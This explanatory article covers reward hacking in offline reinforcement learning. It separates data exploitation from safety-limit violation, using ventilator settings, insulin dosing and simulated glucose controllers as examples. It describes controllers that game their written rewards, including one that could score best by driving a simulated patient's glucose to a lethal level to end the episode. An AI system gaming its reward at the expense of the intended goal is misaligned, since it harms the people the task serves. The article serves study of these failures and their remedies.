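# Reward hacking in offline reinforcement learning when the objective leaves out safety limits

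## Learning from fixed records, rewards and safety limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions, guided by numerical rewards. The program usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to learn a better rule from a fixed set of records alone. These records show decisions that other people or machines made, such as those in the charts of an intensive care unit. Researchers use offline reinforcement learning where trials would be dangerous or expensive, especially in medicine, robotics and industry.

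The resulting rule can fail in two ways that look alike from outside. The program may wrongly estimate that the rule will score highly, so the rule never earns the expected rewards. Or the rule may earn them by crossing a safety limit missing from the objective, such as a minimum blood oxygen level. Researchers have used "reward hacking" for both failures, which obscures the fact that fixing one may not fix the other.

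### States, actions and rewards on a ventilator

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Staff have to keep adjusting it because too little support deprives the organs of oxygen, and too much pressure or volume injures the lungs. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) developed a decision-support system for this task from three public databases of intensive care records, which together cover 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

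They divided each patient's time on the ventilator, the *episode*, into one-hour steps. At each step the patient is in a *state*, described here by 26 variables such as blood pressure, blood gases, urine output and age. The clinician takes an *action*, a combination of six ventilator settings that includes the share of oxygen in the air and the volume of each breath. An hour later the patient is in a new state, and the step receives a *reward*, a number that scores it. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the decisions in the records, in this case the clinicians' own.

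The reward has three parts. One checks seven physiological measurements against safe ranges and pays out the weighted share that lies inside them, between 0 and 1. Another subtracts 1 every hour, so that a policy gains nothing by keeping a stable patient on the machine. The last rewards ventilator-free days, meaning days that the patient spends alive and off the ventilator within roughly a month. What the learner maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

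$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Yousuf and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in one version of their system. At that setting, a reward one day away counts for about 79% as much as an immediate one, and a reward one week away for about 18%.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Nobody can read the return of an action off a chart, since it depends on everything that happens afterwards. The learner therefore keeps a *value estimate* Q(s, a), its prediction of the return that follows from action a in state s. Q-learning, the method behind most of the medical work, improves these estimates one recorded step at a time:

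$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. The rule moves the old estimate slightly towards a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next state. That value is itself an estimate, so the method fits estimates to other estimates. This is called bootstrapping.

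Each estimated action value is the true value plus some error. Even if the errors average out to zero across actions, the highest estimate tends to have a positive error, so the maximum tends to be too high. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten estimates then exceeds the true value by about 1.5σ on average. One version of the IntelliLung system chose among 1,870 combinations of settings, and with that many candidates the excess would be about 3.4σ. The errors of a real neural network are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. The overestimation is harmful because errors are largest for actions that the records seldom contain, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states.

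When a learner that can run trials overrates an action, it can try the action, get a disappointing result and lower its estimate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies the loss of this correction as one of the largest obstacles to learning from records. To improve on the behaviour policy, the learner has to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had acted differently. This quickly takes it outside the *support* of the data, the situations and actions that the records cover well enough to estimate their effects. Actions outside the support are *out-of-distribution*. If the estimate for such an action is wrongly high, the policy will pick it, and the learner will get no new result with which to correct the estimate.

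Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Atari video games to isolate the effect of learning without the chance to correct mistakes through play. They trained pairs of programs with the same network design and learning rule on the same data in the same order. One program in each pair chose the moves that generated the data, while the other learned passively from the results. The passive program generally failed to learn to play well. In about 12 of 57 games, some of its estimates of future reward were far too high, and the error grew as training went on.

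When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive twin the active program's targets, its relative overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem and that the deeper cause is a neural network extrapolating wrongly from data with gaps. Inflated values are therefore a good warning sign of an unreliable policy, but a policy without them may still be unreliable.

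*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical version of this failure. The study used intensive care records from a Boston hospital and, for evaluation, counted a return of +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. No policy can earn more than 1 on that scale, but the average value estimate for a standard learner, a variant of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation, was above 1. The average was higher still for patients with at least one extreme measurement. The learner often recommended breaths above 15 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, a level physicians rarely used; the usual range is 4 to 8. Kondrup and colleagues suggested that overestimation may explain these settings, but they did not prove the link. The results are all estimates from old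 records, and no patient was treated on the program's advice.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means that where data are sparse, the algorithm lowers its value estimates or stays close to recorded actions. When Kondrup and colleagues added a pessimistic term, the average estimate stayed below 1 and most recommendations returned to the ranges that physicians used.

A learner can overestimate an action's value even when data are plentiful. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a learner might favour aggressive pressures merely because narrow, biased records associate them with better survival. This can happen through *confounding*, where a hidden or ignored factor, such as severity of illness, affects both the treatment and the outcome. If physicians mostly use a setting on patients who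 would have recovered anyway, the setting will look good however many such patients the records contain.

### A limit is not a price

Even if every value estimate is exact, the policy can harm the patient when the reward leaves out something that matters or gives it too little weight.

The IntelliLung reward shows how this could happen even in a careful design. Its safe range for oxygen saturation measured at the skin is 88 to 96%, with a weight of 2 out of a total of 12, so an hour outside the range lowers the reward by one sixth of a point. Two related blood measurements carry the same weight, so a real fall in oxygen might lower it by half a point. Because the reward depends only on whether a value lies inside its range, a saturation of 60% lowers it exactly as much as one of 87%. A policy that gained more than it lost this way, say through a shorter time on the ventilator, would earn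 a higher total reward. This follows from the reward's arithmetic, and Yousuf and colleagues report no policy that made such a trade. They acknowledge that their methods may still propose unsafe actions if the dataset contains them.

A *safety limit* is a bound that must hold whatever reward could be had by crossing it. The standard way to write one down is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps a separate signal, the *cost*, to record when the policy crosses the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the form for offline learning:

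$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \kappa$$

Here π is the policy, R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost and κ is the threshold. E with the subscript π is the expectation, the average over all episodes the policy could produce. On the ventilator, the cost could be 1 for every hour with saturation below 88%.

The constraint limits only the average cost across patients. With κ set to one hour, a policy satisfies the constraint even if one patient in 100 spends 100 hours below the limit, as long as the other 99 never fall below it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the guarantee is statistical and individual violations remain possible. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that setting κ to zero rules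 out violations in principle, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if every cost is zero. Most work, however, uses positive thresholds.

Many practitioners replace the constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward, maximising E[R] − λE[C] for some fixed λ. This changes the problem, because enough extra reward can outweigh the penalty. If C counts hours below the limit and one extra hour there adds ten points of return, the unsafe policy scores higher whenever λ is less than ten. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) doubt that anyone can tune such a penalty correctly when the trade-off is between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency.

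Making the penalty weight λ very large sometimes works, and a correct weight does exist for well-behaved (convex) problems. But *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level, say 0.5. The right answer is x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.87. Any penalty weight below 1 puts the minimum at x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 puts it at x = 0, where sin x is far below the limit but the objective rises to 1.

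Their other complaint, which may be more serious for medicine, is about accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement as surely as loosening that limit would, but it can look like routine tuning.

### Reward hacking, and two narrower names

In general usage, reward hacking means doing well on a proxy reward, the one that the designers wrote down, and badly on the true objective, the one that they had in mind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

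$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. The definition is strict because one such pair is enough, whether or not training would ever find it.

Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal importance. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is harmless, because a house with more of those two rooms clean is never worse overall. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving terms out is safe in this setting only if the omitted terms together matter no more than any single remaining term. A safety limit fails that test by a wide margin, since by definition it outweighs all the available reward.

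Other authors use the term differently. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, a paper on chronic disease, apply it to any shortcut that the data permit, including those that arise from accidents in how the records were produced, and call this "the standard reward-hacking problem in offline RL". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term both to an offline policy that picks actions with badly extrapolated values and to a drone that earns its reward for radio coverage while draining its battery to a dangerous level. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, separates reward misspecification from constraint violation and notes that an agent can respect every safety constraint and still hack its reward. Hunt and colleagues, by contrast, use "reward-hacking" to mean breaking a safety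 constraint.

The dispute matters in practice because behaviour alone does not reveal its cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which a program moves around a grid containing pits. With a reward of +20 for falling into a pit, falling in was the best policy under the written reward, and the program learned it in all ten runs. With a reward of +5, the program also headed for the pits, but a better policy existed and it had not learned enough to find it. The authors at first misread the +5 case as reward hacking.

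"Reward hacking" can refer to two different behaviors here, and a single policy can show both. *Data exploitation* means choosing actions whose high value estimates are errors caused by sparse or misleading data. *Limit violation* means earning real reward by crossing a safety limit that the objective leaves out or penalizes too lightly.

Only limit violation fits the strict definition. Suppose policy π keeps the patient's oxygen up, while π′ lets it fall to end ventilation sooner. π′ has the higher proxy return, but π ranks higher under the true objective, and both comparisons concern what would actually happen to patients. However, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses constrained problems as a challenge to the idea that a single reward can express every goal, so the true objective may need a ranking of policies instead of J₂.

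Data exploitation does not fit this definition, because J₁ and J₂ are returns that a policy would really earn, whereas the inflated number in data exploitation is only a prediction. Data exploitation can also occur when the written reward is perfect, and a reward paired with itself is never hackable. The distinction is less clear when the reward is itself a model fitted to data, as with language models trained on human preferences. In that case, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, optimisation can exploit errors in the fitted reward, and a mistake learned from data becomes part of the proxy. In the ventilator example, a fixed formula computes the reward from recorded measurements and outcomes, so a policy optimised towards an inflated value estimate is exploiting only the data.

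## A dosing example that separates the two failures

An invented example with four actions shows how data exploitation and limit violation can occur separately. A clinic has 1,000 records of people with diabetes, each covering one person for one day on one of four insulin doses. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so too little leaves it high and too much can push it dangerously low. Each record gives how many hours the person's blood sugar was in a target range and notes any severe low, meaning blood sugar so low that the person needed someone else's help. Each person gets one dose decision, so the return is the hours in range.

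| Dose | Records | Average hours in range | Severe lows | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 450 | 15 | 3 | 0.7% |
| High | 49 | 17 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Very high | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The clinic's safety limit is a 2% risk of a severe low. The table's figures for the low, medium and high doses are close to the true values. But across all patients, the very high dose would give only 10 hours in range and cause a severe low in 40% of them. Its one clean record is unsurprising, because a patient given this dose has a 60% chance of avoiding a severe low.

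The figures keep the arithmetic easy but are not realistic, since a 2% daily risk would mean about seven severe lows a year. The trade-off does occur in practice. *Development and validation of a prediction model for insulin-associated hypoglycemia* analysed records of hospital patients who were not critically ill. At small doses of background insulin, each extra 0.1 units per kilogram of body weight was associated with about twice the odds of blood sugar below 54 mg/dL. In *Real-life data of hypoglycemic events in children and adolescents*, the group with the best average control spent 9.0% of the time below range, compared with 5.7% and 5.2% in the other two groups. But serious lows were about equally common in all three groups, so better control does not always make treatment less safe.

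Clinical guidelines state the goal and the limit separately. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) recommends that many adults spend more than 70% of the day in range, or about 17 hours. It also recommends less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54, and says clinicians should reduce or change treatment when a patient doesn't meet these limits. In the invented clinic, the medium dose falls short of 70% and the high dose just reaches it, so an objective that included only the time-in-range goal would favor the high dose.

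### Two rules and four learners

A learner that optimizes only the reward picks the very high dose because it has the highest average. This is data exploitation, since the learner predicts 20 hours but patients would get 10, fewer than on the low dose.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give a more extreme version in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. One action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records. Another 999 actions succeed 1% of the time and have one record each. For at least one of these poor actions, the only record will almost certainly be a success, giving it a perfect average, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average almost never picks the good one. They also prove that a single large overestimate can ruin the choice, whereas underestimates do little harm as long as one good option has a roughly correct value.

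The same error occurs when developers train language models on human preferences. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calls it "Type I Reward Hacking" and constructs cases with three options in which a single record of a poor option can mislead several standard methods. The resulting policy has at least about a 10% chance of being clearly worse than the best available one. These methods try to keep the new model close to the initial model, but that does not protect them, because closeness to the initial model does not depend on how many records an option has.

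To address the problem, the learner can consider only doses with at least 30 records. It then excludes the very high dose and picks the high dose, as it would with any minimum from 2 to 49. The estimates behind this choice are sound, and patients on the high dose do get 17 hours in range. But about 8% of them have a severe low, which is four times the limit, so this failure is limit violation.

The best-known rule of this kind, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), is slightly less strict. It copies the behaviour policy wherever there are too few records, so in the clinic it would still give the very high dose to one patient in 1,000. The paper also derives a minimum count from a performance guarantee, which comes to roughly 27,000 records per dose for four doses, 95% confidence and a loss of at most one hour in range. *More for Less* (2023) notes that the rule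 treats the minimum count as a setting to tune.

The drawback of the count rule is that it would also reject a very high dose that truly gave 20 hours. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses a case where some actions have unlimited records and the rest have one each. In that case, being cautious about rare actions gives a better guarantee than picking the action with the highest average, unless the well-recorded actions are the worst.

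Now suppose the learner has no minimum count but rejects any dose with an observed risk above 2%. It rejects the high dose but picks the very high dose again, because the only patient who received that dose did not have a severe low. The limit is correct, but the learner applies it to an estimated risk, and an estimate from few records can be wrong about risk as easily as about reward.

With both rules in force, only low and medium remain, and the learner picks medium.

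| | No limit on risk | Observed risk at most 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **No minimum count** | Very high: 20 hours predicted; really 10 hours, 40% risk | Very high: 20 hours predicted; really 10 hours, 40% risk |
| **At least 30 records** | High: 17 hours, about 8% risk | Medium: 15 hours, about 0.7% risk |

Neither rule is enough alone in this example, because adding only the limit changes nothing and adding only the count replaces one unsafe dose with another. Researchers have run the same two-by-two comparison on real sepsis records, with one rule for data support and one for physiology.

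### What the records can establish about risk

An observed risk of 0% is stronger evidence of safety after 500 patients than after one. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the highest risk that would still produce as few severe lows as were observed at least 5% of the time. For medium, with 3 severe lows in 450 records, it is about 1.7%. For very high, with no severe lows in its single record, it is 95%, so almost any risk remains possible. The lower bound is the lowest risk that would still produce as many severe lows as were observed at least 5% of the time. For high, with 4 severe lows in 49 records, it is about 2.8%. The records are therefore good evidence that medium's risk is within the limit and high's is above it.

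If the learner compares the upper bound on risk with the limit, instead of the observed risk, it picks the medium dose without any minimum count. No minimum is needed because even a dose with no severe lows needs about 150 records before its upper bound falls below 2%. The medium dose passes narrowly. A fourth severe low would have raised its bound to just over 2%, and the learner would have picked the low dose instead, with three fewer hours in range per patient.

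Some offline methods use this idea with neural networks. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several separate estimators of the cost and requires an upper confidence bound computed from them to stay within the limit, which leaves fewer policies to choose from. It argues that an error in the reward estimate is harmless as long as the actions stay in the right order, whereas an underestimated cost can make the policy unsafe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) both lowers reward estimates and raises cost estimates for unsafe and out-of-distribution actions.

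Caution about the reward alone can look like safety. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses a common form of pessimism, which subtracts from each action's average a penalty that shrinks as records accumulate. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of records of action a and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With four doses, δ at 5% and rewards rescaled to a 24-hour day, the penalty comes to 1.8 hours for medium, 5.5 for high and 38 for very high. Medium then has the best score, 13.2 hours against 11.5 for high, and the learner picks it without any information about severe lows.

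This success depends on how few patients happened to receive the high dose. If the high dose had 120 records with the same average, its penalty would fall to 3.5 hours and the learner would choose it. More data would make this learner less safe, because better estimates would only confirm that the high dose earns more of the reward the clinic specified.

### Putting a price on severe lows

Instead of a limit, the clinic could subtract a penalty of λ hours for each severe low. The score of a dose is then its average hours in range minus λ times its observed risk. High and medium score equally when

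$$17 - 0.0816\lambda = 15 - 0.0067\lambda$$

which gives λ of about 27. Medium and low score equally at λ = 450. Among these three doses, high wins when the penalty is below about 27 hours, medium wins between 27 and 450, and low wins above 450.

A wide range of penalty weights selects the medium dose, but the calculation doesn't use the 2% limit. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a penalty weight sets a trade-off, and the level of the constraint follows from it. If the high dose gave 19 hours in range instead of 17, the lower end of the range for medium would rise from 27 to about 53. A penalty of 40 would then select the high dose instead of medium, although neither dose's risk had changed. A learner with the 2% limit would still pick medium.

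Sometimes no penalty selects the best dose within the limit, as in the earlier cosine example. Suppose medium gave 12.3 hours instead of 15. It would still be the best dose within the limit, but high would win at any penalty below about 61 hours and low at any penalty above that. A weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the trade-off between reward and risk, and medium would lie just inside the line that joins low and high.

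With four doses, the clinic can work all this out on paper. With a neural network, each new penalty weight requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have at least half its weights at zero, and the search for the right penalty took seven runs. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and if the clinic were willing to trade severe lows for hours in range at a fixed rate, a penalty would be the right tool.

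The learner picks the very high dose at every penalty. That dose has an observed risk of zero, so the learner subtracts nothing from its 20 hours, however large λ becomes. With the true figures, the learner would reject it even without a penalty, because its 10 hours is the worst of the four. A developer who thought the learner picked very high because the reward was badly weighted might keep raising λ, which would not change the choice. If the developer then added a minimum record count but left λ at 1,000, the learner would pick low, and patients would lose three hours in range in exchange for a level of safety the clinic had not asked for.

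### Would the policy earn the predicted reward?

We can tell the two failures apart by comparing the reward the learner predicted with the reward the policy would earn if someone ran it. If the policy would fall short of the prediction, the learner has exploited the data. The objective is at fault when the policy would earn the predicted reward but break a safety limit.

The very high dose fails this test because it delivers only 10 of the predicted 20 hours. The high dose passes, delivering the 17 hours predicted, but it breaks the limit. Both doses cause too many severe lows, so looking at the harm alone would not distinguish the two failures. In offline learning, nobody can simply run the policy to measure the hours it delivers, so in practice that figure has to come from a simulator, a careful trial or a statistical estimate.

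*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) tests two algorithms that adjust the insulin a simulated person with type 1 diabetes takes before meals. The reward penalised low blood sugar, but the standard algorithm often proposed treatment that made lows more common. In some trials, the new treatment also scored worse than the old one on the written reward, penalty included. A badly chosen penalty weight cannot explain those cases, because the algorithm was trying to maximise that same reward. It had misjudged the treatment from limited data.

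The alternative algorithm changed the treatment only when a statistical test indicated, at a set confidence level, that lows would not increase. It did not make lows more common in any of the 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of simulated data.

High and medium are a hackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though the learner with both rules picks medium. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out more generally that hackability does not show whether the trained policy is good or bad, let alone catastrophic.

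Other classifications cover only faults in how the designers set up the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing what they reward, and loosely constrained environments, which they fix by enforcing limits they had left implicit. The high dose could belong to either category. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a scheme that includes misweighting, which would cover a penalty below 27 hours. Neither scheme covers the very high dose, because its predicted reward is wrong under any objective that counts hours in range.

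### When both failures occur together

A single choice can involve both failures. Suppose the 49 patients on the high dose happened to average 19 hours in range, while the true average is still 17. A learner with a minimum count of 30 picks the high dose and predicts four more hours in range than on the medium dose. Two of those hours are estimation error. The other two are real, but they come with a risk above the limit. Correcting the estimate would not change the choice, because 17 is still more than the medium dose's 15. Adding the limit would change the choice but leave the estimate wrong.

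A failed prediction therefore doesn't show that the objective is sound. The developer also has to ask which dose the learner would choose if every estimate were correct. In the original example, too, the reward-only learner would choose the high dose if it had correct figures for the very high dose, so data exploitation had been hiding the gap in the objective.

### Plentiful records that mislead

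So far the false predictions have come from having few records, but confounding can produce them in a large dataset too. Suppose the very high dose has 500 records instead of one, still with an average of 20 hours and no severe lows. It now meets the minimum count, and the upper bound on its risk is about 0.6%, which is within the limit, so the learner with both rules picks it.

Suppose also that a third of the clinic's patients are resistant to insulin and need a great deal of it, and that the other two thirds are sensitive to it. Doctors can tell which is which, but the records do not include this information. The doctors gave the very high dose only to resistant patients, who did well on it. Sensitive patients would get 5 hours in range and have a 60% risk of a severe low. If the policy gives the dose to everyone, the average is

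$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 20 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 5 = 10 \text{ hours}$$

and the overall risk is two thirds of 60%, or 40%. These are the same true figures as before, this time behind 500 accurate records.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes confounding as a difference between two distributions. One is p(y | x, a), the outcomes y among patients with recorded features x who happened to receive action a. The other is p(y | x, do(a)), the outcomes if someone assigned action a to all patients with those features. The learner needs the second, but the records contain only the first. In the clinic, the first averages 20 hours and the second averages 10.

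This is still data exploitation by the separating question, because the policy would not earn the predicted reward. But pessimism, the usual remedy, does not help here, because it responds to uncertainty and a systematic bias in well-covered data does not show up as uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about a related error, fitting a model of the wrong form to ample data. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends combining conservative objectives, to handle gaps in the data, with causal adjustment, to handle confounding.

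*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche et al., 2023) shows that this kind of error can persist even with infinite data. The paper constructs two "worlds" that would produce exactly the same records but have different best actions. In the clinic example, one world would have the resistant patients, while the other would have no hidden factor and the very high dose would suit everyone. No analysis of the 500 records alone can tell these worlds apart.

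The method trains several models that all fit the records but are based on different assumptions about the hidden factor. It then lowers the value of actions on which the models disagree. This improved results on a sepsis benchmark and on health records, but it depends on at least one of the models being close enough to the truth.

Recording the hidden factor, each patient's sensitivity to insulin, would help more. The table would then have separate rows for sensitive and resistant patients, and the row for sensitive patients on the very high dose would contain no records. Requiring a minimum number of records would rule out that dose for sensitive patients and still allow it for resistant ones.

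## Blood glucose control in simulated patients

The clinic in the last example made one dosing decision per person per day, but people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies cannot produce insulin, have to make them all day long. An "artificial pancreas" automates these decisions. A sensor reads the person's glucose every few minutes, a program picks an insulin dose and a pump delivers it. Good simulators exist for this task, so most of the learners below trained by trial and error on virtual patients. These learners can correct their wrong estimates, so if one still behaves badly, the reward is the first thing to suspect. A few studies have also trained learners on records alone. All the outcomes in this section are simulated.

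### The simulator and the risk score

Most studies use the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver and how injected insulin lowers it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. An open-source version comes with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a separate controller for each simulated patient. Every five minutes, the controller received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. In the main version, it received no information about meals, which varied in time and size, so it had to infer them from rising glucose.

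The reward was the negative of the Magni risk, a score that Lalo Magni and colleagues published in 2007. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, write it for a glucose level g in mg/dL as

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\,\big[\,3.5506\,\big((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\big]^2$$

The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280, so a fall of 69 counts as much as a rise of 141. The difference between low and high readings grows farther from 139. A level of 40 scores 84, while 238, equally far above 139, scores only 15. The asymmetry is deliberate because low glucose can quickly cause coma or death, whereas high glucose does most of its damage over years.

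Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in range, as the invented clinic did, and found that the Magni risk led to less low glucose. Their results also show that controllers with similar time in range can differ in how much low glucose they allow. They compared a learner with a PID controller, the most common design in commercial pumps, which sets the dose from how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. With meals announced to both, the learner and the PID controller had similar median times in range (77.1% and 76.5%), but the median time below 70 mg/dL was zero for the learner and 3.2% for the PID controller.

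### When ending the episode pays

The Magni risk is never negative, so the reward is never positive, and every further step can only lower the total. Suppose a controller keeps the average risk at 10 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss from carrying on is

$$10 + 0.99 \times 10 + 0.99^2 \times 10 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-0.99} = 1{,}000$$

The simulation stops when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, and the controller then receives no further penalties. Fox and colleagues point out that a controller could therefore maximise its reward by driving glucose to a deadly level as fast as possible.

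Whether killing the simulated patient improves the controller's score depends on how much risk builds up before death. By the Magni formula, a steady fall from 139 to 10 mg/dL loses about 840 if it takes one hour and about 1,300 if it takes two. The first is less than the controller would lose by keeping the patient alive at an average risk of 10, and the second is more. Early in training, however, a controller's average risk is much higher than 10. At an average of 20, it would lose 2,000 by keeping the patient alive, so either fall would score better.

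This is a pure case of limit violation. The controller's estimate is correct because a short episode loses less reward, and more data would only confirm it.

As a remedy, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for any episode in which glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Even after a day's discounting, the penalty still counts for about 5,500, several times the loss from continuing the episode. In six of the virtual patients, it cut the share of ten-day test runs that ended in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%. The danger to a real person is probably lower than these rates suggest, because the virtual patients never eat in response to falling glucose.

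Enough reward could in principle outweigh any finite penalty, but this one is so large that no plausible gain would. However, it does not apply until glucose falls to 10 mg/dL. Clinicians already consider 54 mg/dL seriously low, and between 54 and 10 only the ordinary Magni risk penalizes the controller.

For controllers that had already learned on another patient, Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. At an average risk of 10, each step then earns 90, and ending the episode forfeits about 9,000. Adding a constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount. When a policy can affect the length, the constant determines whether longer episodes increase or decrease the total reward. The hourly deduction in Yousuf and colleagues' ventilator reward has the opposite effect, favoring shorter episodes. Even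 with the added 100, the glucose reward turns negative again below about 36 mg/dL, so the fix suits only controllers that rarely let glucose fall that low.

The penalty in the reward did not make the controllers safe on its own. Performance varied widely during training, and the failure rate depended heavily on which version of a controller the researchers kept. When they kept the last version, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they kept the version with the lowest risk in a validation run, nearly a fifth did. The rate fell to 0.07% when they added a hard limit to the selection, discarding every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation and then choosing the one with the lowest risk from the rest.

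The remaining failures were easy to miss. The controllers that had started from another patient had no catastrophic failures in more than 12 simulated years of testing, but had 20 in the full set of 9,000 ten-day runs.

### Cheap insulin against good health

The Magni risk does not account for how much insulin a controller uses, and Fox and colleagues list possible overuse as a limitation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this omission to study a conflict between two rewards. The proxy reward was a health-risk score, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit for low glucose. Controllers with larger neural networks lowered the health risk further but gave more insulin. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, or 70 days' supply for someone who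 needs 60 units a day. The extra insulin still cost more than the visits it prevented, so when judged by cost, the controllers that kept the patient healthier were hacking their reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that puts the price of insulin first. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, if two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, either can be the proxy. The definition therefore does not determine which version is right, and someone has to decide what the treatment is for. In medicine that choice is usually easy, and the rest of this discussion follows Laidlaw and colleagues in putting health first.

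They also propose a narrower definition of reward hacking, which starts from a *base policy* that represents ordinary behaviour. For glucose, the base policy imitates a PID controller. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

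$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here R is the true reward and J is the return. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. The base policy sets a threshold, so a policy that improves on ordinary care is not a hack, even if it is not the best possible. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one concerns only what optimisation produces.

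This threshold can miss breaches of safety limits because the true return is an average. A controller could beat the base policy on average health while causing more severe lows in a few patients, and this would not count as hacking under the definition.

Reward hacking was severe in the glucose task. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero mean better health.

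| Controller | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the insulin-cost proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy's actions | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to its visited states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone left the simulated patient about eight times worse off than the base policy did. Keeping the controller's actions close to the base policy's prevented this harm but brought no improvement. Keeping both the states it visited and its actions close to the base policy's achieved about 86% of the gain from training on the true reward, even though this method did not use the true reward in training.

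### Why similar doses can lead to different glucose levels

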